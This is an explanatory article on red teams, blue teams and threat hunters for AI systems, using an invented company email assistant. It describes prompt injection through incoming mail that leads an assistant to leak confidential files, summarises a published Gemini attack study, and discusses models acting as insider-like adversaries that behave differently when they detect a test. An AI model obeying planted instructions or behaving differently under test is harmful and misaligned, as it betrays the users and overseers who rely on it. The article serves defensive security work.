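# Authorized red teams, blue teams and threat hunters for AI systems

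## What red teams, blue teams and threat hunters do for AI systems

Red teams, blue teams and threat hunters are groups that an organisation authorizes to look for weaknesses in its own systems and for attacks on them. A red team attacks a system as a chosen adversary would, to find out whether anyone could break it. A blue team monitors the system, detects attacks and responds to them, and its results show whether the organisation would notice a real attack. Threat hunters start from a hypothesis and search for intrusions or misuse that have already happened without triggering existing alarms. These practices developed in computer security, and organisations now apply them to AI systems, meaning one or more AI models together with the software, data, tools and permissions around them.

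In this invented example, a company of 2,000 people has given its staff an office assistant. The assistant is a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, connected to the company's mail and documents. It reads both and can send messages. Each employee opens 25 sessions with it per working day, which makes 50,000 sessions a day and 1,000,000 in a month of 20 working days. The assistant's design is ordinary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a real red-teaming exercise against a similar assistant, which had access to private company data and could read, write and send mail.

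### The parts of an AI system

The model is only one part of the assistant. Around it are the standing instructions that the company wrote for it, the mail and documents that it retrieves for each request, the tools with which it searches and sends, the permissions that limit those tools, and a good deal of ordinary software such as the log-in page and the connection to the mail server. When the assistant searches a mailbox, opens an attachment and then sends a reply, it works as an agent, an AI model that acts over many steps through tools. Three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), use a similar definition. In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), an agent system typically consists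 of at least one generative model and the "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools. (The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most of the field writes AI.)

Retrieved data are an unusual weak point. The model receives the employee's request, the company's instructions and the text of an incoming email as one stream of words, and nothing reliably marks which words are instructions. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the model reads to make it act for them. A stranger can do this by sending the company an email, without breaking into anything.

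| Part | Red team tries to | Blue team watches | Threat hunters search for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | make it act against its instructions | refusals, blocked outputs, sudden changes in behaviour | old sessions in which it obeyed an outsider's text |
| Instructions | override them or extract their text | changes to the text | edits that nobody approved |
| Retrieved data | plant text that the model treats as an order | incoming mail and documents | planted text still in the archive |
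| Tools | turn a permitted action to a forbidden end | unusual recipients or volumes | messages that no employee requested |
| Permissions | reach files beyond the user's own rights | new grants, refused access | valid access that fits no task |
| Ordinary software | go around the model altogether | server and network alarms | stolen accounts, altered logs |

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that attackers exploit a system's weakest link, whether that is the model or the software around it, so testing only one of them fails to imitate a real attack. Published research mostly covers one or the other. They cite a review in which none of 69 papers on conventional red teaming described an attack on an AI component. All 99 papers on AI red teaming did, but none of those reported the usual groundwork, such as scanning the system for weak points. Commercial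 teams may well do better than the papers suggest. A system's security also depends on how its parts interact, since individually safe components can form an unsafe system, and proper controls can secure a system built from insecure ones.

### The roles and where they come from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours in "red team" and "blue team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red for the enemy. In the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. The NSA applied the idea to computers in the 1980s by having independent evaluators attack classified systems as an outsider might. Few people in AI knew the term "red team" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference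 DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Attention has since moved from chatbots to agents, and NIST (2026) has focused its latest draft taxonomy of attacks on agents.

NIST's glossary describes a *red team* as people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack". Without permission from the host, the organisation whose system the team tests, the same acts would be an intrusion, so the team and the host agree on written rules of engagement in advance. According to the glossary, the team aims to improve the defence by demonstrating what successful attacks do and what works against them. For AI systems, "people" is now too narrow, because automated tools, including some AI models, do part of the attacking.

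Majumdar and colleagues would widen the term "red teaming" much further, to mean an exercise in critical thinking that should begin before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. This is good advice for a design review but less useful for someone who has to authorize a red team, because a host can hardly limit critical thinking the way it can limit an attack.

Official definitions are less settled for the blue team. NIST defines a *blue team* both as a group that defends an organisation against mock attackers and as a group of specialists who review a customer's network and recommend repairs, often before a red team arrives. Here the term means the defenders, whose work continues after an exercise ends. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs attack tests on banks and other financial firms, includes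 defence against "simulated or real attacks" in the blue team's work. Only this broader definition makes sense for the office assistant, because hardly any of its million monthly sessions would belong to a test.

Under the same regulation, the blue team does not know that a test is under way. The Commission reasons that staff who knew would be more alert than usual, which would distort the outcome. The control group, which many organisations call the white team, consists of the few people who know of an exercise, supervise it and can stop it. One of the definitions in NIST's *White Team* entry is similar: a small group with prior knowledge of an unannounced test, who observe it and keep it within its scope. The European Commission wants the control group to be as small as possible. The group must also learn of any detection, so that it can contain the emergency response to a simulated attack.

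In a joint exercise, or "purple teaming", the red and blue teams work together openly to test and improve detection. The red team repeats an attack, the blue team checks what its monitors recorded, and they try again after a change. This can quickly fix a blind spot, but it cannot show whether the defenders would have noticed the attack unprompted. Consistent with this trade-off, the Commission's rules allow joint work during the active attack phase only as a last resort, and call for it afterwards, when the teams replay the attack.

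Threat hunting is the youngest of these practices. In *TTP-Based Hunting*, a report from the US research organisation MITRE, Daszczyszak, Ellis and colleagues (2019) still called it an emerging term and cited a 2017 survey in which 45.1% of organisations hunted without any documented method. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RA-10 Threat Hunting* contrasts hunting with protections such as firewalls and automatic intrusion detection. Daszczyszak and colleagues explain why those protections miss things. An alarm that matches known network addresses or file fingerprints fails once the attacker changes them, which is easy to do. An alarm for unusual behaviour goes off too often because normal behaviour varies so much.

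Definitions of threat hunting differ on whether the hunter should assume that an intruder is already inside. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, writes of adversaries who "have entered the defender's networks", while Daszczyszak and colleagues define hunting more broadly as the proactive detection and investigation of malicious activity within a network. The broader definition suits an AI office assistant better, because the person misusing it may be an employee with a valid account. A hunter might also hypothesize that a supplier's hijacked mailbox has been sending hidden instructions for weeks, and search old sessions for messages that no employee requested.

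### Two jobs under one name

"AI red teaming" can mean protecting a system from attackers or protecting people from the system. CSET gives an example of each. In the first, an attacker hides instructions to obtain company data through an enterprise assistant. In the second, an ordinary user asks a legal question of a general chatbot that has some legal knowledge, relies on its false answer in court and may face a fine.

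The office assistant needs both kinds of test. One red-team member checks whether an outsider's email can make it send out the sales forecast. Another checks whether it would send a colleague's medical note to the whole department when an honest employee asks for something harmless. Misuse also belongs with the protection of people, because an employee who has the assistant write threats does harm through a system that may be working as built. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) takes a broad view of incidents that covers all of these cases, from cyberattacks on AI systems to harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

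Unintended actions have become a greater concern as agents have become more capable. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues wrote that misaligned systems, which act against their developers' intentions, appeared to pose very little risk. By October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA had issued ten voluntary practices for managing incidents in which an agent, without direction from its operator or an adversary, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's controls.

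Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming should be merged into conventional security, which already has established ways to get permission, report findings and imitate real adversaries. Opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different and that security's procedures would impose the wrong structure on a young field. The best argument for the merger is that attackers ignore the boundary between AI and software. That is convincing wherever there is an attacker, but it is less relevant when a model gives false legal advice without being attacked. Testing for that requires knowledge of law more than of networks, and Sinha and colleagues themselves recommend bringing in psychologists, chemists or virologists when the harm calls for them.

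### Neighbouring kinds of work

A conventional penetration test looks for technical and configuration weaknesses, often in a single system, while a red-team test follows a whole attack through an organisation's people, processes and technology. The European Commission draws this distinction but blurs it by calling its own red-team tests "threat-led penetration testing". NIST's *red team exercise* entry likewise describes an attempt to compromise missions or business processes. An unannounced test that imitates a known criminal group but examines only the assistant's mail connection has features of both. Its narrow target makes it a penetration test, but it also yields some evidence about the blue team.

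Fixed benchmarks test every system with the same prompts. They are easy to repeat and useful for comparing systems, but CSET points out that a static set of prompts may miss what happens over a longer exchange and does not keep up with new attacks. A human red team changes its approach after each failure. If a company reruns last quarter's successful attacks after every update, the rerun is a benchmark, even though red-teamers discovered the attacks. Passing it shows only that the old attacks no longer work in their old form.

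Capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can find flaws in software, and needs no adversary. It overlaps with red teaming when testers try to bypass a model's safeguards (the filters and refusal training that stop it from giving harmful help) to learn how much harmful help it could give without them. Such a test produces separate findings about the safeguards and the capability, and a report should not combine them into one score.

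Content moderators decide what to do with material that real users have written or requested, while red-teamers write the objectionable requests themselves. A moderator who rewords a forbidden request in twenty ways to see which versions pass the filter is red teaming and needs authorization. The strain can be much the same in both jobs. Sinha and colleagues advise red teams to limit their members' exposure to disturbing material and to provide recovery services.

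Using AI as a tool in ordinary network attack and defence is also a separate subject, because the target is different. A red team that attacks with an AI model is doing AI red teaming only if the target is itself an AI system, such as the office assistant, rather than a payroll server. NIST's preliminary Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 distinguishes between securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. Red teams, blue teams and threat hunters for AI systems work on the first of these. *From Promise to Peril* (Abuadbba, Hicks and colleagues, 2023) covers the use of AI for defence and attack, such as language models that draft phishing mails for a red team or summarise threat reports for a blue team. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, includes the case of a low-skilled attacker who used commercial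 AI services to exploit stolen passwords.

### What changes when the target is an AI system

Unlike most software, a language model often responds differently to the same request, because it normally picks each next word partly at random and because the mail and documents around the request change from day to day. One failed attack is therefore weak evidence that the same attack will keep failing. Suppose the office assistant mishandles one session in 100,000. A red team that ran 1,000 comparable and independent trials would have about a 1% chance of seeing the failure at all, while the company, with its million sessions a month, should expect about ten cases in that time. Red teams have to repeat their attacks and report the success rate along with the number of trials, and the blue team will still encounter failures that testing missed.

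AI failures are also harder to explain than ordinary software failures. Common software vulnerabilities tend to result from specific, isolated mistakes, and an engineer can find the faulty lines in code that people wrote to be readable. Sinha and colleagues describe AI models as largely opaque by comparison, because testers see the inputs and outputs but often cannot tell why a particular failure occurred. They concede that the difference is one of degree, since closed commercial software can be just as obscure to an outsider. Still, a red-teamer who makes the assistant forward a confidential file may be able to report only how often it happened and under what conditions. The engineers then cannot be sure whether a change has removed the cause or only one way of triggering it.

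Some weaknesses have no complete fix. Researchers have known for over a decade that small, deliberate changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it, and Sinha and colleagues see little progress against such attacks. Conventional security has a few similar problems, such as the Spectre flaws in modern processors, and manages them with layers of protection that make attacks harder. NIST (2026) presents a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI and supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating. The company with the office assistant will therefore have to keep paying for the blue team and the hunters, however well the red team does its work before launch.

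## Writing the threat model

A red team cannot try everything, so the host first decides which attacks matter and writes a threat model stating who might attack, with what access and aim, and which harms count. CSET considers this the core design feature of a red-teaming exercise because it determines which tests are allowed and how to judge the system's behavior. CSET compares the exercise to a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. The bank would give them lockpicks and rope if it feared burglars, but personnel files if it feared someone who might persuade an employee to open the vault. If the bank equips the team for the wrong threat and the vault stays shut, it will overestimate its security.

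### The parts of a threat model

Organisations use different headings for much the same content. Microsoft's AI red team uses five in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025): the system, the actor the team imitates, the actor's techniques, the weakness that makes the attack possible, and the impact. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) says that Google's AI red team defines who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want before working out the steps. Neither list includes the behaviour that counts as a pass. A host needs to define this, or its engineers and the red team will argue about it after the test.

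The table fills in each part for the office assistant. All its entries are invented.

| Part | What the host decides | Entry for the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | what it wants to protect | confidential documents in mailboxes and shared folders |
| Adversary | whom the red team imitates | an outsider without an account |
| Aim | what the adversary wants | to have confidential documents sent out of the company |
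| Knowledge | what the adversary knows at the start | staff addresses, and that an assistant reads the mail |
| Access | what the adversary can touch | can send mail to staff, nothing more |
| Budget | skill, equipment and time | ordinary computing skills, a laptop, many attempts |
| Route in | the path from access to asset | instructions hidden in mail that the assistant reads for an employee |
| Harm | who suffers, and how | rivals learn the company's plans; customers and staff lose their privacy |
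| Pass | the behaviour that the host accepts | the assistant does the employee's task and sends out nothing confidential that the employee did not ask it to send |

Assets need more thought than the short entry suggests. In its guidance on threat modelling for AI, Microsoft adds user trust, correct answers and the integrity of an agent's actions to the usual list. It also tells developers to map the system as it really runs, including how the software assembles the prompt, which outside data come in, which tools the model can call and where a human approves. Such a map of the office assistant would show that a stranger's mail and the company's confidential files can both end up in the text the model reads for a single request, and that the model can then call the tool that sends messages.

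The modest budget is realistic. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants, which read a user's mail and calendar. They assumed an adversary who knew the victim's address, could send a mail or an invitation, and had no special training in attacking AI models. The researchers worked only on their own accounts and demonstrated 14 attack scenarios, some of which extracted private mail or deleted appointments. They also note that an attacker can add more victims at almost no cost. The outsider in the example could write to all 2,000 employees and would need only one success.

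The attacker's knowledge is easier to get wrong. An outsider without an account cannot see how the assistant responds, so they learn little from a failed attempt. A red-teamer who reads every response and adjusts the next email is imitating a stronger adversary than the one in the table. That may be the right choice, since a determined outsider could buy a similar product and practise on it, but the company should make that choice openly and record it.

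The pass entry requires the assistant to finish the employee's task because an assistant that refused to open any mail would leak nothing but be useless. The company should also decide in advance how to score a test in which the model follows the hidden instructions and tries to send the sales forecast to a stranger, but a permission check blocks the message. It should record a pass for the system and a failure for the model, because the next update may remove the check.

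### One model in two products

CSET set out the threat models for its two exercises, on the enterprise assistant and the general chatbot, in a table.

| | Enterprise assistant | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges | reads, writes and sends mail; opens private company data | converses with users |
| People involved | attackers with some knowledge of the system, who manipulate it on purpose | ordinary users, perhaps with no knowledge of law or of AI's risks |
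| Vulnerability | follows hidden instructions and sends company data to the attackers | gives legal advice, some of it false |
| Harm | outsiders publish the company's finances or plans, or use them against it | users rely on the advice in court and face fines or sanctions |
| Possible defence | ignore malicious instructions in mail; alert human support | decline to give legal advice; point to reputable sources |

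Even if a developer built both products on the same language model, each would need its own threat model. The chatbot has no mail to leak, and a false statement about the law is its main failure but a minor issue for the assistant. The model's supplier therefore cannot give its customers a complete threat model, and testing the model alone reveals little about the risks of either product. Fabian and Rosenblatt report that the vast majority of AI security issues appear only once a product lets the model act. They think a model on its own is rarely an attractive target, except to someone who wants to steal it.

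A single product can also need several threat models. CSET notes that a tool that tricks an enterprise assistant into leaking data by email does not test for the risk that the assistant destroys digital infrastructure on its own, because there the user means no harm and the damage is different. The company with the office assistant likewise needs a separate threat model for the honest employee and the misdirected medical note.

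### Ranking the threats

Once a host has listed several threats, it has to decide which to test first. Nassi and colleagues adapted a method from a car-security standard that scores damage and likelihood separately. An attack's damage is the highest of four scores: financial, operational, safety and privacy. Its likelihood is the average of six scores, for equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and what the victim has to do. Each of the six ranges from 0 (hard for the attacker) to 3 (easy).

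Their typical attack needs a laptop (3), a computing graduate's skills (2), no particular timing (3), the victim's address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a routine request from the victim, such as asking for recent mail (2). These scores average 2.5, which is above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely". Phishing through the assistant scores 0 on the last factor because the victim has to type in personal details, so its average drops to about 2.2, which is "likely". A grid then combines likelihood with impact. A very likely attack is rated critical if it exposes private mail and medium if it deletes an appointment. Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. They estimated that countermeasures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

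The attack in the office assistant's threat model would also score 2.5. However, the company would have to redraw the damage scale, because the highest financial band starts at a loss of $10,000. That threshold is sensible for a private person but far too low for a firm of 2,000 people.

A worse flaw is that averaging can rate an attack "very likely" even when the adversary cannot carry it out. An attack that requires knowing the assistant's internal design scores 0 for knowledge, but if it is easy in every other respect, its average is again 2.5, or "very likely". A host should first remove the attacks its chosen adversary cannot carry out, then rank the rest. The six scores also don't cover whether anyone wants to make the attack or how often it works, and the host needs evidence for both.

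Fabian and Rosenblatt note that threat models for AI have less evidence behind them than those in ordinary computer security, which draw on plentiful data about past breaches, because real attacks on AI have so far been rare. Google's red team fills the gap with new research and with reports from Google's threat intelligence groups, which study active attackers. Smaller hosts can start from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a grade for the evidence behind each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. The same release added the theft of data through an agent's own tools, which the company fears from its assistant.

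*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that sorts the catalogue by these grades, a move to monthly releases, and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one collaboration. The grades do not measure how common an attack is, since one incident anywhere is enough for "realized". A demonstrated technique that takes a single email may deserve attention before a realized one that requires access to the training data. MITRE keeps a companion catalogue, ATT&CK, for routes through ordinary software. In October, MITRE added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK, along with an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure (*Updates*, 2026).

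Incidents involving similar products are more informative. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, clears inboxes and sends emails (MITRE, 2026), much as the office assistant might. Sundar (2026) reports in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that MITRE mapped OpenClaw incidents to the catalogue and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. A chokepoint deserves a high rank even if it does little damage itself, because blocking it can stop several attacks. Few companies publish their incidents, but MITRE (2024) set up a scheme for trusted contributors to exchange anonymised reports.

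The company's logs are the only evidence about its own mail. If they contain repeated attempts to plant instructions, the company should rank the threat higher. If they contain none, it should check whether its logging would have caught one before ranking the threat lower.

### Recording what is left out

The office assistant's threat model excludes administrators, theft of the model's weights, and physical access. An administrator can change the assistant's instructions and permissions directly, so a test that hides instructions in mail does not show what a dishonest administrator could do. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and a thief who copies them harms their owner without the assistant sending a message. Locks and badges control physical access. All three may be serious risks, and the company has decided only that this exercise will not examine them.

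For each exclusion, the record should give the reason, any other control that covers the risk, the name of the person who accepts the remaining risk, and a review date. That person should be a manager who answers for the assistant and could pay for more protection or switch it off. The red team cannot accept the risk because it would not bear the loss. A new tool or wider permission should trigger an earlier review. Fabian and Rosenblatt warn that an attack that is relatively harmless today could become devastating as the technology changes. This could happen, for example, if an assistant gains the right to make payments.

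### Models tested without their systems

Sinha and colleagues think AI red teams often skip most of this work. They describe teams that concentrate on the model, don't specify the adversary and ignore easier ways to achieve the same goal. One of their examples is research on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Critics object that jailbreak researchers seldom check whether a web search would turn up the same material, and that they pursue small gains in success rates instead of asking what harm a successful jailbreak would cause.

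The objection about easier routes applies to the office assistant. An outsider who wants the sales forecast could hide instructions in an email, or could send an employee a link to a fake log-in page and use the stolen password. If the fake page works more often, even a perfect fix to the assistant would do little to protect the forecast. The company should list both routes, even if a phishing test already covers the fake page. It should still test the hidden instructions separately, because they can work without any employee making a mistake.

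Sinha and colleagues cite the review of 69 conventional and 99 AI papers as evidence. Among other groundwork, the AI papers left out the pre-engagement stage, when a team and its host would normally agree on a threat model. None of them reported an attack on the system's ordinary software. The comparison has limits. Six of the seven people who cite it also wrote the review. Its clean split over attacks on AI components comes partly from how the review sorted the papers. It also counts only what researchers reported, and researchers writing about a new attack have little reason to describe a planning meeting. At least two companies, Microsoft and Google, do include the attacker in their published methods.

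*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reached similar conclusions. It surveyed cases and research and found it unclear what AI red teaming means and what role it can play in regulation. It also said that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Sinha worked on both papers, so they are not independent. Majumdar and colleagues, a separate group, also object to the focus on flaws in individual models. But a tighter threat model would not satisfy them, because they also want tests of behaviour that emerges when models, users and surroundings interact.

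### Exploring without a list

A threat model can contain only harms that somebody thought of. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* states that nobody can anticipate every misuse or emergent behaviour. Sinha and colleagues insist on structure but also observe that AI models routinely succeed and fail in ways that people do not predict. The office assistant might answer an automatic reply from a supplier's assistant, which answers back, and the two might exchange messages all night, each quoting a little more of the attached contract. No adversary is involved, and a team working through the table above would have no reason to test for this.

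This is a reason to let some testers explore without a list, to choose testers with different habits and jobs, and perhaps to include people from outside the profession. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of public exercises that do the last of these. But red teaming takes a lot of skilled labour, and Sinha and colleagues want that labour spent on the vulnerabilities that real attackers are most likely to exploit. They do allow speculative threat models to discover new techniques, provided the team grounds them in reality.

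The two approaches yield different results, and a host can use both if it keeps them separate. Only structured testing can support a statement such as "no leak in so many trials against this adversary", because testers who explore have no fixed target and stop when they find something interesting. Exploration produces a list of surprises. It makes sense for most companies to spend most of their effort on the ranked threats, reserve a fixed part for exploration, and turn each serious surprise into a new threat model with its own pass criterion. The next exercise can then measure how often the exchange with the supplier's assistant happens.

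### When the model may be the adversary

So far the model has been the target. Sinha and colleagues note that misalignment differs substantially from existing security threat models because the software itself becomes the adversary. They compare it most closely to the insider threat, in which an employee abuses legitimate access.

The comparison with an insider helps fill in the table. Like an insider, the model already has access to the files and the sending tool, and it knows its own instructions. A company cannot read an employee's intentions, so it plans around what the employee's access would allow. It can do the same for the model by leaving the aim blank and asking what the worst use of the assistant's permissions would be. The usual precautions against insiders also apply to the model: narrow permissions, a second approval for serious actions, and logs that it cannot alter.

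The office assistant differs from a dishonest employee in scale and motive. A dishonest employee is one of 2,000 and has one person's files. The assistant runs in 50,000 sessions a day with the rights of whichever employee is using it, so across those sessions it can reach nearly everything the staff can reach. A fault in the model may be present in every session at once. Companies rely on background checks, pay and the fear of dismissal to keep employees honest, and these have no clear equivalent for a model.

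Unlike with a human suspect, the company can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times, change one detail and compare the results. The comparison is less reliable if the situation is unrealistic, because a model that can tell a test from ordinary work may behave differently in the test.

A threat model for this case also has to separate causes that look alike from outside. If the assistant sends a confidential document to a stranger, it may have obeyed a hidden instruction, misunderstood its user or acted on an aim of its own. Better handling of incoming mail would address only the first cause. Testers can rule out that cause by removing all planted instructions and giving the assistant a legitimate task that would be easier to finish if it broke a rule. If it still breaks the rule, they have to vary the task to learn whether it misread the request or understood the rule and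 ignored it. The company should therefore cover the assistant's own behavior in a separate threat model with separate tests, and should not treat success against an outside attacker as evidence about that behavior.

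## Deciding who does what, inside and outside the organisation

Now that the company knows which attacks on the office assistant matter, it needs people to carry them out, look for them and act on the results. It also has to keep certain powers separate. If the manager who runs the assistant can also end an exercise, they may stop an embarrassing test early. A red team with the final word on how serious its findings are would be judging its own work.

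### Six roles

This is one workable division of duties for the company.

| Role | Decides | Sees | Must not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | which attacks to try within the scope, and in what order | the threat model, the rules, the results of its own attacks | leave the scope, keep company data, or settle how serious a finding is |
| Blue team | how to investigate an alarm and respond to it | logs and alarms; after the exercise, the red team's full record | seek out the date of an unannounced exercise, or tune alarms to the red team's habits |
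| Threat hunters | which hypothesis to pursue | old sessions, mail and server logs, as far as privacy rules allow | browse colleagues' mail without a hypothesis |
| Control group | whether an exercise starts, pauses or stops | the plan, the red team's actions, every detection | give the blue team hints, or stop a test because the defenders are losing |
| System owner | how to repair a weakness | the findings, and whatever the owner needs to keep the assistant running | change the assistant quietly before a test, or edit the findings |
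| Person who accepts the remaining risk | whether to repair, restrict, switch off or live with a weakness | the original findings, the owner's reply, the cost of a repair | leave the decision to the red team or the owner |

One person can hold two of these roles, and in a firm of 2,000 people somebody probably will. Hunters can come from the blue team, since both defend the assistant and neither should know the date of an unannounced exercise. The control group is harder to staff because it needs someone who can restore the assistant if a test breaks it, and that person usually works for the system owner. Telling only that engineer about the exercise in advance is safer than briefing the whole department.

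A manager more senior than the system owner should decide whether to accept the remaining risk, because an owner who has promised a launch date has a reason to call a weakness tolerable. The red team still contributes to the decision. Sinha and colleagues expect the team to demonstrate a weakness and make a fair case for the risk it poses, and they expect the host to work with the team on a remedy.

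### What each arrangement can measure

Only an unannounced exercise between separate teams properly measures whether the blue team notices an attack, how long that takes and what it does next. But an exercise with one hidden attack gives only one detection time, for whoever was on shift that day. If the blue team misses the attack, the two teams have to replay it together to find out why. The logs may never have recorded the assistant's message to a stranger, or an analyst may have closed the alarm.

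If the company announces the exercise, it can still measure how well the assistant resists attack, because telling the security staff does not change the model's behaviour. It can also check what the logs captured. But it learns little about how alert staff are day to day, and the assistant's owner might tighten a permission the week before and loosen it the week after. Comparing the assistant's settings on the day with those of the previous month would expose that.

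A joint exercise measures coverage before and after a change. Coverage is the share of attempted attacks that the monitors record and report. In a combined arrangement, the same people attack and defend. This is cheap and quick, because whoever gets a hidden instruction past the mail filter can improve the filter the same afternoon. It can measure whether a known attack works and whether a repair stops it, but not detection, because the defenders already know where to look.

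A sensible mix for a company of this size would be combined work for routine checks, a joint exercise after any major change to the assistant, and an occasional unannounced attack by outsiders.

### What red-teamers say about their work

Organisations often don't separate the roles this much. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming for generative AI or worked closely with those who did. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience. They worked for technology companies, outsourcing firms, universities and government projects.

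In several organisations, the same people did both red-team and blue-team work. One interviewee described a job that included planning and simulating attacks, writing up the results and suggesting improvements. An engineer on an app for trying on clothes and make-up said her team monitored data and divided simulated attacks among its members. Ren and colleagues attribute the overlap partly to tight resources and partly to AI systems' need for continual adaptation. A university researcher told them the overlap can be a drawback, because red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for flaws along the same lines and become less creative.

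Two outsourced red-teamers described pressure to lose. One was on a team testing weather-forecasting software, which generated false disaster warnings and found it could pause the sensors linked to the system. Leaders then ordered the team to halt the attacks. "They want the blue team to win," he said. In the other's project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers. He said that on the fifth day of testing his boss hinted that they should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later.

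These may be two accounts of the same project, since both men mention false weather warnings and both red teams had six members. The order to halt may also have been reasonable, because a competent control group would have stopped the test too if the sensors were in real use. Only the red-teamer's version is on record, so we cannot tell whether the leaders were worried about the service or about their reputations.

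A sample like this can show that such things happen and suggest how. Eleven participants said that red teaming began only after developers had built the software, which makes serious problems expensive to fix and gives managers a reason to resist the findings. The interviews cannot show how common the pressure is, even within China. The researchers recruited through social networks and referrals from participants, so people with similar experiences may have brought each other in. Newcomers also see little of the reasons behind leaders' decisions. The study did not measure whether combined teams miss more weaknesses than separate ones.

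As a simple precaution, the control group should write down its reason for every halt and send it to the person who accepts the remaining risk. That person can then tell whether the group stopped the exercise for safety or to keep the blue team from losing.

### Should AI testers join the security team?

Many companies already have people who test their networks, and must decide whether AI testers should join them. Sinha and colleagues favour a merger, partly because attackers ignore the boundary between AI and software. They also argue that extending security's existing rules and tools would be faster and cheaper than starting again. AI systems contain more and more ordinary software, so AI testers will need security skills anyway, and security teams will meet AI in nearly everything they test. Security teams have also adapted to new technology before, including the internet, cloud services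 and connected devices.

The opposing camp, which fears that security would impose the wrong structure, wants new, separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, as well as separate bounty programmes (which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses) with their own rules. Sinha and colleagues give this view only a short paragraph before rejecting it, but it deserves more discussion. Conventional disclosure works best when one supplier can repair one product, but an AI flaw may have no complete repair and may affect models from several suppliers at once. Sinha and colleagues partly concede this when they recommend longer disclosure periods for such flaws and more coordination among the parties.

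Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found a way to extract training data from a language model and told OpenAI, which fixed it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. They blame poor coordination and want AI developers to adopt the security field's disclosure culture. Their opponents could reply that the same case supports having a specialised centre, which would have known which other models to check. Neither side has compared merged and separate teams in a controlled way. Several advocates of merging work at the Software Engineering Institute, a US research centre that publishes a guide to the disclosure procedures they recommend.

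Within a single company, the case for merging is stronger. The office assistant needs one tester who can hide instructions in emails and another who can attack the log-in page, both working under the same rules and control group. Otherwise, each may assume that the other has tested the connection between the model and the mail server. The company can organise its testing without settling whether the world needs a separate disclosure centre for AI.

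### Choosing outside testers

Outsiders bring different habits and don't depend on the system owner for promotion, but they aren't necessarily independent. Both red-teamers who described pressure to lose were outside contractors. The entries below show the usual pattern, though an agreement can change any of them.

| Tester | Access | Independence | Publication | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
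| Contractor | whatever the contract grants | limited: the host pays and can hire someone else | usually needs the host's consent | a few known people with working accounts |
| Government institute | by agreement, sometimes before release | free of sales pressure, though not of politics | the government and the developer settle it | secrets leave the company |
| Bounty hunter | usually the public product | chooses what to attack, but the host decides what to pay for | often after an agreed delay | little extra access, many strangers |
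| Embedded assessor | works inside the company, with some or most of an employee's access | depends on funding, personal ties and who can end the arrangement | writes its own report, which the host may redact | sees internal tools and trade secrets |

The company with the office assistant would probably start with a contractor. A bounty makes more sense once the company has fixed the easy flaws, because otherwise it will spend its time sorting duplicate reports of them. It should also decide beforehand what bounty hunters may publish and what legal protection they have. Sinha and colleagues say leading AI suppliers often fail to offer this protection to researchers acting in good faith.

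Government institutes and embedded assessors mainly examine the developers of the most capable models. Their work also matters to customers, who can seldom inspect the models they buy and have few other independent sources of information about them.

### How much access to give

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to a model, information about it and time to test it. They combine the first two into three levels, AL1 to AL3. At AL1, evaluators can send the model requests and read its responses, and they receive minimal documentation. AL2 adds substantial information and a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. AL3 gives comprehensive information and full access to the model, including its weights.

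Evaluators with more access to a model are less likely to miss a dangerous ability or overestimate one. For example, an evaluator who can see a model's written reasoning can better tell whether it is refusing a task or is unable to do it. Time is often what evaluators lack most. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

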